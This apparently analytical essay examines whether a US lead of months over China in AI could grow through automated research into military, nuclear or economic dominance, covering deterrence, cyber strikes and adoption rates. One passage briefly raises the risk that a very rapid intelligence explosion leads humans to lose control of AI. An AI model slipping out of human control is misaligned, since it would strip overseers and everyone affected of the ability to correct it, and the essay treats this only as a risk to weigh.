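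Sceptics think AI has so far made only the easy discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and lists several prominent researchers who share the sceptics' view. If they are right, the gains from each new agent could be large at first and then stop until a much better agent arrived.

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. Those forecasts predate most of the changes of 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others reported tentative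 extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

AI is clearly doing much more of the research than it was a year ago. There is little evidence yet that this has made progress much faster, but a large speed-up before the end of 2029 is plausible enough that its effect on America's lead matters.

### Two outcomes for the same lead

Suppose AI research becomes 25 times as fast, and call the pace before the speed-up ordinary progress. In one case, the best American company automates its research first and the best Chinese company follows exactly the same path seven months later. During those seven months, the American company makes 25 months of ordinary progress every month while the Chinese company makes one. The gap starts at seven months of ordinary progress and grows by 24 each month, so by the time the Chinese speed-up begins it has reached

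7 + (24 × 7) = 175 months,

or about 14 and a half years. The lead on the calendar is still seven months.

Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen was partly about a country three years behind. If research became just over five times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal three years of progress at the ordinary pace.

In the other case, both countries' companies speed up on the same day and keep the same ratio of compute. The formula for converting compute into months gives a 13-month lead for a 16-fold compute advantage when effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that growth becomes 25 times as fast, the capability gap stays the same, but the lead falls to 13 ÷ 25 = 0.52 months, or about 16 days. The measured seven-month lead would shrink to just over a week.

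| Speed-up | Gap if China follows seven months later, in ordinary progress | What a 13-month lead becomes if both speed up together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 21 months | 4.3 months |
| 10 times | 70 months | 1.3 months |
| 25 times | 175 months | 16 days |

A 25-fold speed-up lasting seven months would be an extreme forecast even among people who take an explosion seriously. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Forethought describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little faith in the exact numbers. Still, its estimates make the threefold row of the table a better guide than the 25-fold one.

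Even if both sides automate their research on the same day, the lead could grow, because the side with more chips can run more AI researchers. Suppose an American company runs enough of them to multiply its talent by 1,000, and a Chinese company with a sixteenth of the chips multiplies its talent by about 60. If the relation implied by the AI Futures figures holds at both scales, the American company speeds up 25-fold and the Chinese company about sevenfold. The gap would then widen by about 18 months of ordinary progress every month. Epoch AI also argues, without these numbers, that AI-run research could widen the capability gap while the compute gap stayed fixed.

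### What would decide the outcome

If the two countries learned nothing from each other, the return to research, *r*, would largely determine whether the gap between them grew. With *r* above 1, the country with better software would also improve it faster, so a small initial lead would keep growing. With *r* below 1, research would get harder for the leader faster than its AI improved, and the follower would narrow the gap until it was no larger than the difference in chips could sustain.

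The United States would probably automate AI research first, because its companies have the best models and far more chips for running them as researchers. How soon China followed would matter more than its position in today's rankings. Forecasts of how long China would need to match the newest American models run to nine months or more. In the example with a 25-fold speed-up, each month of delay before China followed would add 24 months of ordinary progress to the gap. An individual company would also gain the lead before its country did. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even developers with a small technical advantage could end up far more powerful than their rivals, so an American company might pull ahead of other American companies as well as Chinese ones.

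Chinese companies can distil a model only if they can use it, so a leader that kept its best models private would make copying much harder. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before announcing it. That delay made little difference at the ordinary pace of progress, but if progress were 25 times faster, the same delay would hide almost three years' worth of ordinary progress.

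A company that keeps its best model secret gives up revenue that could help pay for chips, since companies fund chips partly by selling access to their models. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes permanent because capability, use across the economy and reinvestment reinforce one another. Withholding the best model would weaken that loop in order to protect the one in which AI speeds up AI research. This would probably be worthwhile during a short, fast explosion, since the company could sell a weaker model and use the best one for research. The lost revenue would matter more if the acceleration took several years.

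The economic loop is unlikely to produce explosive growth before 2029. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Growth became explosive within six years. Even if OpenAI met its target of an automated researcher in March 2028, the six years would end in 2034.

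Leaks could keep the two countries close together even if the leader withheld its models. Burtsev models how this works when several developers learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.8 times as large at the same company and 0.3 times as large at its rival. Either company's gains would shrink with every cycle if it worked alone, but the two companies' combined gains would be 1.1 times as large each cycle as in the one before, so their progress would accelerate.

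Burtsev simulates two groups of laboratories, one that shares few ideas and one that shares many. The closed laboratories gradually diverge. The open group puts less effort into research but goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed group. He chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts. For the United States, the simulation suggests that sharing ideas could speed up American progress but shrink the lead over China.

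In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think a very large gap would be hard to open because a rival could steal the leading model. If a rival did this when the gap was widest in the 25-fold example, it would gain 175 months of ordinary progress in a day, but a week later the leader's newest model would be almost six months of ordinary progress ahead of the stolen one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that successive gains in algorithmic efficiency could produce a substantial lead if returns didn't diminish.

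Even without theft, the gap would shrink again if the leader's burst ended soon enough. Suppose the American company speeds up 25-fold for three months and then returns to its ordinary pace. The gap grows to 7 + (24 × 3) = 79 months of ordinary progress and stays there until the Chinese company begins its own three-month burst at the end of the seventh month. By the end of the tenth month, the gap is back to seven. If the American company instead hit a ceiling and stopped improving, the Chinese company would eventually catch up.

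Estimates of how far software can improve before reaching any such ceiling are among the least certain in the debate. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors accepted that the paper's range was much too narrow and that it should have given very dramatic explosions more probability. The paper also reports an estimate that a million-fold gain in software might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, to 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast. If software can improve that much, a follower might have to wait a long time for the leader to run out of improvements.

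The gap might also be much wider in some skills than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect a near-term acceleration to be strongest in work that a computer can check automatically, such as software and mathematics, and weaker in messier fields. An American company could therefore gain a huge advantage in designing algorithms but a much smaller one in running a factory or planning a campaign.

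Automated research would probably widen the capability gap at first. American companies would probably start earlier, run more AI researchers, and have strong reasons to keep their best models private. Forethought considers a threefold speed-up more likely than not in an intelligence explosion. At that speed, a seven-month lead would be worth less than two years of ordinary progress. It would be worth a decade only if research became about 17 times as fast and stayed that fast until China followed. If the speed-up was short, the United States would have its largest advantage for only months.

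## Could a lead of months defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

A lead of months would very probably be too short for the United States to disarm China. American forces would have to find and destroy nearly every Chinese nuclear weapon at once, or block its use, with methods that nobody could test beforehand. Such a lead could still give the United States a serious advantage in hacking, intelligence or a conventional war.

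### The case for a decisive lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition owed this to technology such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

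By his figures, a century of progress would take ten years, a tenfold speed-up. A lead of two to three years would therefore be worth roughly 20 to 30 years of military technology, as in the Gulf War, and a seven-month lead would be worth just under six years. For a seven-month lead to be worth even 20 years, military technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as it did in the twentieth century.

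Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be enough after a rapid intelligence explosion relies on a different mechanism. The country with the first superintelligent systems might win before deploying them widely, by using them to shut down a rival's forces through hacking, design new bioweapons or guide swarms of small drones that threatened every opposing leader. These weapons would need much less manufacturing than a new generation of aircraft and missiles.

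He doesn't expect nuclear weapons to protect the loser. Better sensors could locate its submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage its nuclear forces from within, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. His conclusion depends on six steps, and critics have disputed all of them.

| What has to be true | Main objection |
|---|---|
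| The United States gets far enough ahead and stays there | China steals the model, copies it or sabotages the project |
| The people in charge keep control of the AI | A very fast build-up makes losing control more likely |
| The AI produces usable weapons before China catches up | Testing, manufacturing and training take time |
| The weapons prevent nuclear retaliation | Submarines, mobile launchers and other hidden weapons are too hard to eliminate all at once |
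| A president trusts the weapons enough to use them or threaten to | Nobody can test them fully, and a mistake could cost American cities |
| China then does what Washington wants | Military superiority often fails to produce obedience |

### What it would take to prevent retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with a devastating one. An attacker could remove that ability by destroying all the enemy's weapons in a "splendid first strike", by cutting the communications that carry launch orders, or by intercepting whatever the enemy launched. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined all three methods in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they explained why they doubt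 that AI would make any of them reliable.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mostly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint sonar signals with magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes, and it could direct fleets of underwater drones. But most of these drones can't operate for long, and some sensors would have to sit in waters the rival could reach. The rival could also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figures, so missing a single boat could be catastrophic.

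Trucks that carry nuclear missiles look like an easier target. AI is good at finding patterns in large collections of images, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can study them. Better analysis could greatly shrink the area that an attacker would have to search and then bombard. But China could respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys, or driving its launchers faster and moving them under cloud, and none of this requires AI as good as America's.

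The attacker also has to destroy every weapon at once. Suppose a country has 300 separately hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently. On average three weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 5,800 per weapon. In a real attack the failures would probably be linked. One error in shared software could spare dozens of weapons, and planners might discover it only after the attack had begun.

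Missile defence has the same problem. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. The same success rate against 300 nuclear missiles would let three through. Long-range missiles are also much harder to stop, because they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrive in under 30 minutes and can release decoys that cost less than the interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI might help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors, but the system would still take years to build, and the countries it was meant to stop would see it being built.

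A nuclear power can attack without missiles, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country facing a near-perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

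That leaves the command systems. America's network consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken such networks, and the hardest to assess. Hackers would probably need access for a long time, and the defender might detect the intrusion and mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. They also couldn't rehearse on the real network.

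Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to launch a response if an attack killed its leaders. Fearon adds that cutting communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored contact.

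### How deterrence could still weaken

These objections mostly depend on the defender having time to react. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could create a dangerous period in which one country's AI improved faster than its rivals could protect their weapons. China might not even know that it needed to respond if, for example, American analysts suddenly learned to find launchers in data they already collected.

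From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. This advantage lasted far longer than a few months, but it never gave the United States the ability to launch a splendid first strike, one that would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

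Some specialists worry more about how slowly nuclear forces change. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, notes that work on the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. AI might find ways to defeat such weapons faster than governments could modify them. The paper recommends preparing many different means of attack that don't share the same weaknesses. Generous, Cook and Pruet think constant innovation could probably always preserve some way to retaliate. Their advice is about the American deterrent, but China could follow it too.

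An imperfect attack could also be worthwhile for the attacker. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation, and notes that military planners have long considered strikes to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. American policy has also long aimed at damage limitation, on the reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI let the United States destroy 90 percent of China's weapons, an American threat to escalate would be more believable.

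Most academic theorists reply that the remaining 10 percent, or 30 weapons in the example of 300, would still be intolerable. Damage limitation could bring some leverage, because a president who expected to lose fewer cities might take more risks in a crisis. But it would not let Washington dictate terms to a government that was fighting for survival and could still destroy several American cities.

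Fearon compares the effect of nuclear weapons on contests between states to replacing wrestling matches with auctions. In a wrestling match, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. In a nuclear crisis, each side in effect bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may bid more because it has more at stake. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, but they haven't been able to make it give up its nuclear programme.

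The remaining possibility is a weapon that nobody has thought of. Aschenbrenner mentions a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. Fearon calls this kind of argument "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. An unknown weapon is possible, and becomes more likely as the capability gap grows, but it is a poor basis for policy because a government can't estimate how long a lead it would need to invent one.

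### How large a lead would be enough?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage would take a much larger lead than anyone is likely to have. If AI progress is pictured as a series of numbered levels, they think the leader would more plausibly need to be many levels ahead, for instance at level 30 when its rival was at level 15. Believers in a decisive lead often seem to assume that one level would be enough. The two philosophers cite a historical study by Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that countries can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On that view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. A rival that saw the gap growing could also steal the leading model or attack the data centres.

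The best reply is that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of months into one of years. If AI research became 25 times as fast for seven months, the leader could gain more than 14 years of ordinary progress, which might be many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a rapid explosion would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a good reason not to attempt it, but a leader that kept control might still get far enough ahead.

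AI progress doesn't translate directly into military progress, because even fourteen years of software advances wouldn't by themselves put sensors in the ocean or build interceptors. A country with a seven-month lead would have to rely mainly on attacks that needed little new hardware.

For that kind of attack, numbered levels can instead understate the value of a small lead, because a model that is only slightly better in general may be the first that can carry out a particular attack from start to finish. The claim that months are enough is therefore most plausible in hacking, where a model can find and exploit a weakness without waiting for anything to be manufactured.

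### Hacking as a test

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He included "wonder weapons" among the possible consequences, such as a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the enemy completely unable to strike back in cyberspace. Even after such a strike, the enemy would still have its nuclear missiles. Mitre presents the strike as a possibility to plan for and does not estimate its likelihood.

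American companies got the strongest hacking models first in 2026, but Chinese companies were not far behind. The British hacking tests and the projections for when China would match Claude Mythos Preview suggest that the United States can expect to have a new hacking ability to itself for perhaps six months to a year. A skilled intelligence agency could steal a lot of information in that time. But success against a simulated network is weak evidence that a model could break into a nuclear command system, which its owner isolates from other networks and guards more carefully than almost anything else.

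Using such a model for defence also conflicts with using it for attack. Once a developer publishes a repair, everyone who installs it is safer, including people in China, and American spies can no longer exploit the flaw there. If the government kept the flaw secret, its spies could keep using it, but American banks and hospitals would stay exposed. OpenAI gave defenders the first chance to use GPT-6 Cyber by restricting it to approved security customers. It's still unclear whether defenders have gained more than attackers overall, because governments don't publish the flaws they keep for themselves.

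The history of cyberwar is another reason for caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. AI could change this by finding more flaws and exploiting them faster. Fearon thinks that if only one side had that ability, it could disable the other's communications and surveillance and greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while. If both sides had it, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

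A lead of a few months in hacking can therefore matter militarily. The advantage would probably be greatest in the first days of a war, before the victim repaired its systems or switched to others. To disarm a nuclear power, the attacker would have to use those days to destroy hundreds of hidden weapons by means other than hacking.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The American monopoly on this revolutionary weapon lasted four years, about seven times as long as the present US lead in AI.

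America's nuclear monopoly gave Washington little control over Moscow. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin, which the Western powers then supplied by air. The bomb didn't deter Stalin from starting the blockade, though it may have made him more wary of attacking the transport planes, and it probably reassured governments in Western Europe.

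Winter-Levy argues that American leaders held back from a pre-emptive nuclear strike because they thought the public would not tolerate one, and because they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Even with a nuclear monopoly, their ability to strike was also limited. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, and slow propeller-driven aircraft would have had to deliver them. The Soviet Union could have responded with its huge army in Europe. It also had spies in the American bomb programme, and its first bomb closely followed an American design.

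China would be in a stronger position in 2029 than the Soviet Union was in the 1940s, because it already has nuclear weapons that can reach American cities. But an AI advantage might be easier to use than the bomb was, because a president who could disable Chinese weapons by sabotage, without killing millions of people, would have fewer moral and political reasons to hold back. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about what a future president would do. America's nuclear monopoly in that decade is better evidence that a rival may refuse to give in even when it has no equivalent weapon.

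Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear age. He models his proposed deal with China on the American offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build bombs. But the dates don't fit a lead of months very well. The attempt at international control during America's nuclear monopoly failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost two decades after the monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union helped negotiate it.

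### Advantages short of dominance

A lead could still matter a great deal in conflicts where neither side's survival is at stake. Fearon cites drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance. AI could bring similar gains, especially through faster and more accurate targeting.

Taiwan is the case that matters most to the United States. Chinese missiles already threaten American bases and ships in the western Pacific, and Fearon warns that better targeting could help China disable them early in an invasion. An American lead would at least keep China from getting that ability first, and would give American forces some time to hide and spread out their own missiles. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where improved sensors can find them. That would suit the United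 States in a war over Taiwan, where it would be helping to defend the island.

However, better AI can't change how much each government cares about Taiwan. If Beijing would accept a greater risk of nuclear war over the island than Washington would, part of the American advantage would disappear once the crisis became serious enough.

Trying for more than these limited advantages would also create risks. If China feared losing its deterrent, it could build more warheads, keep its launchers moving or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Winter-Levy thinks measures like these would probably preserve deterrence but make an accident more likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger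 to American security.

For the limited advantages, adapting quickly may matter more than being first. Mitre told the senators that this had usually been true of military innovations. He expects AI to affect basic features of warfare, such as whether hiding is easier than finding an enemy, and whether a few precise weapons can beat many cheap ones. China could gain from such changes even with models six months behind America's, if its armed forces put them to use sooner.

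## How quickly can better AI be turned into national strength?

An AI model adds nothing to a country's strength until people use it, and adoption takes years in most of the economy and the armed forces. A lead of six or seven months could matter a lot for work done entirely in software, such as hacking or analysing intelligence, but by itself it would do little to expand America's economy or arsenal.

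A bank that wants AI to approve loans has to connect the model to its records, satisfy regulators, decide who answers for mistakes and retrain its staff. A rival that finished this work two years ago with a slightly weaker model is probably better off. Anthropic accepts that countries are in a similar position. It divides the competition with China into the quality of models, their use at home, their spread abroad and each country's political stability during the upheaval AI causes. It considers quality the most important, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply around the world.

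### What earlier industrial revolutions suggest

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known case for caring less about which country is first. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. He argues that a great power rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. The older theory held that a country rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries.

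Ding's first case is Britain, which led the first industrial revolution. He credits its trade associations and the evening lectures at its mechanics' institutes with training a large class of ordinary engineers, who introduced machinery in one industry after another. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but American firms used computers more widely, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

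American inventors were often not the first to innovate, even in the industries that made the country rich. Chang Che of the New Yorker, whom Ding's publisher quotes, writes that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

Other scholars tested the argument in a 2025 review roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues). Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but says nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it was too small, whereas China has four times America's population and could match America's output with a quarter of its income per person. Ding replies that Japan's economy peaked at 71 percent of the size of America's, while China's is now around 65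 percent and much further behind in efficiency.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the rivals differed in more than adoption. In 1900, for example, the United States had more people and natural resources than Germany. Still, the cases are good evidence that a country can invent less than its rival and gain more. Ding expects the United States to do well from AI because it is better placed than China to train AI engineers and spread them through the economy.

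His theory also implies that the benefits come late. Drezner cites the economist Zvi Griliches, who argued that an industry can take a generation to make the best use of a new technology. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months in 2029 will hardly matter by the time most of the gains arrive.

### Could AI install itself?

Unlike electricity, AI may be able to do much of the work needed to adopt it. Two of Ding's reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can copy itself and replace workers, and so could drive most of its own spread. An AI system as good as a skilled programmer could write the software that connects it to a company's records, test that software and teach the staff to use it, and a company could run thousands of copies. The shortage of trained engineers, which Ding thinks has held countries back since the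 age of steam, would then largely disappear.

Ding briefly takes up the objection in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He allows that self-improving AI could be different, but points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". The engineers' main job became designing the AI agents' working environment, giving them goals and checking their work. Ding thinks an entire economy or army would need much longer to reorganise in this way.

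The experiment is better evidence about AI in 2026 than in 2029, since better agents might clean up after themselves. But some delays aren't caused by a lack of skill. A hospital needs legal permission before AI can prescribe drugs, and a power company may reasonably want to watch a new system for a year before trusting it with the grid. AI that could install itself would probably spread through software companies in months and through hospitals, utilities and factories over several years.

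### Weeks or years in the armed forces

Anthropic thinks armed forces can adopt better AI much faster than Ding thinks they can. It says that when a new model is better at finding software flaws, choosing targets or coordinating drones, a government can field the improvement in "weeks, not years". According to ChinAI, the company bases this claim on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also thinks people have exaggerated how much AI has changed drones.

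The two timescales apply to different tasks. An army that already has thousands of drones, with radio links and a way to update them, can install better software in weeks, but an army without them first has to buy the drones, train crews and work out new tactics. Hacking fits Anthropic's description best because it needs no new equipment.

Slow adoption doesn't erase a lead if both sides are equally slow. Suppose American companies develop a capability *L* months before Chinese ones, American forces take *A* months to field it, and Chinese forces take *C* months. The American head start in the field is

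*L* + *C* − *A* months.

If the United States develops a model seven months before China and both countries' forces take three years to adopt it, the American head start is still seven months, although the wait gives China more time to copy the model. If American forces take 18 months and Chinese forces take 12, the head start falls to one month. If Chinese forces take only six, China has the capability five months before the United States.

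America has recently put AI to government use quickly in some cases and slowly in others. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million staff. The next month Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make new models available within 30 days of their public release. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has shown publicly how much Claude contributed.

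Buying large numbers of new machines took longer. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones and other autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds.

China's armed forces are also buying commercial AI. Anthropic says they have used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. These purchases are evidence of interest, but not of how well the systems would work in combat, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. Nobody can estimate *C* with much confidence, but a difference of six months or more between the two sides' fielding times is plausible and would matter as much as the whole American lead in models.

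### When a company's lead is not the government's

American forces can use the best American models only if the companies and the government agree on terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked the companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

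On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Anthropic went to court.

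The government could risk this dispute because other suppliers had models of similar quality. It would have fewer choices if one company automated AI research first and left the other American companies far behind. The six months allowed for replacing Claude was about as long as America's lead over China, so a dispute at the wrong time could use up most of that lead. However, the restrictions served a purpose, because a country can become stronger without being better off if its government uses AI to watch its own citizens.

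China's government probably has more power over its companies, but it doesn't automatically get access to their AI either. Anthropic claims that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding sees some truth in this, because Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the state. But according to a study he cites, the rules are unclear about who must report and how serious a flaw has to be, and the responsible ministry may not be able to handle all the reports.

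Ding also argues that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry, and that the US military probably leads the world in getting private firms to help it adopt cloud computing. Weaknesses like China's would slow a whole army's adoption of AI much more than they would slow a small intelligence unit with a good hacking model.

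### Offices in America, factories in China

JPMorganChase describes an American strategy concentrated on the most advanced models and hardware, and a Chinese one that emphasises wide use, exports and cheap open-source models that are "good enough". According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Americans justify historic levels of investment with the large productivity gains they expect soon, while China invests more narrowly, in manufacturing and consumer products, partly to avoid a bubble.

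China's State Council, its cabinet, set out a national adoption strategy called AI Plus in August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Officials could meet these targets by getting people to own the devices, even if firms became no more productive.

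Chinese firms lag in adopting cloud computing, through which most companies rent advanced AI. Ding reports that they adopt cloud services at half the American rate. Anthropic adds that businesses use China's open-weight models less than closed frontier models. Kahl and Mitre's worry about American adoption also covers factories, so these findings don't necessarily contradict it. The United States is probably ahead in using AI for office work, and China in using it in industry.

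The first large gains from transformative AI would probably come in office work, since a program can write contracts or design chips without new machinery. That would favour the United States for a time. Firms also have to control the AI they install. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five said they had a mature system for governing them.

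Jackson, a researcher at RAND, expects frequent accidents as firms connect unpredictable agents to already complicated systems. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable when a system has many interacting parts and little slack. Jackson therefore thinks countries should compare the benefits of AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. For example, suppose AI brings the leading country a net gain of 2 percent of output a year, while a more careful follower starts seven months later and gains 3 percent. The follower would match the leader's total gain 21 months after the leader began, and exceed it from then on.

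China's advantage is largest in manufacturing, where it accounts for close to 30 percent of world output, against about 17 percent for the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and 34,200 in the United States. If American installations doubled every year and China's stayed the same, the United States would need a little over three years to match China's annual installations.

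Today's industrial robots mostly repeat fixed movements, so these numbers don't measure how well either country could use robots controlled by advanced AI. But the suppliers and technicians who keep existing robots working would also be useful for AI-controlled ones. Beijing also prioritizes "embodied intelligence", its term for AI in robots and other machines. Even if an American model designed a better drone, China might be able to build more drones than the United States.

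Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that the United States could get around this problem by using other countries' factories. In its example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build better robots. The United States would have to share the gains, and the German manufacturers might keep most of them if several American AI companies competed for the work. Forethought expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States even if America has a big lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere.

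It also estimates that, soon after AGI arrives, the stock of machines and other physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the stock would grow by about half during a seven-month head start. Its author later thought faster doubling more plausible, because a software intelligence explosion might come first, so that much more capable AI would be running the factories.

### How much a head start adds to growth

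Even very fast growth takes years to change the balance between large economies. Suppose a country has a quarter of world output, about the American share, and AI lets it grow 30 percent a year while everyone else grows 3 percent. It begins with a third as much output as the rest of the world combined, so it has to triple its relative size to reach half:

(1.30 ÷ 1.03)^*t* = 3, which gives *t* = 4.7 years.

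If the fast growth began at the end of 2029, the country would reach half of world output in the second half of 2034. The seven-month head start alone would raise its share far less, from 25 to 27.6 percent, because the country would gain about 15 percent relative to the rest of the world. If the other countries then began growing at 30 percent too, its share would stay at that level.

| Leader's growth per year, with 3 percent elsewhere | Time to reach half of world output | Share after seven months |
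|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 16.7 years | 25.7 percent |
| 30 percent | 4.7 years | 27.6 percent |
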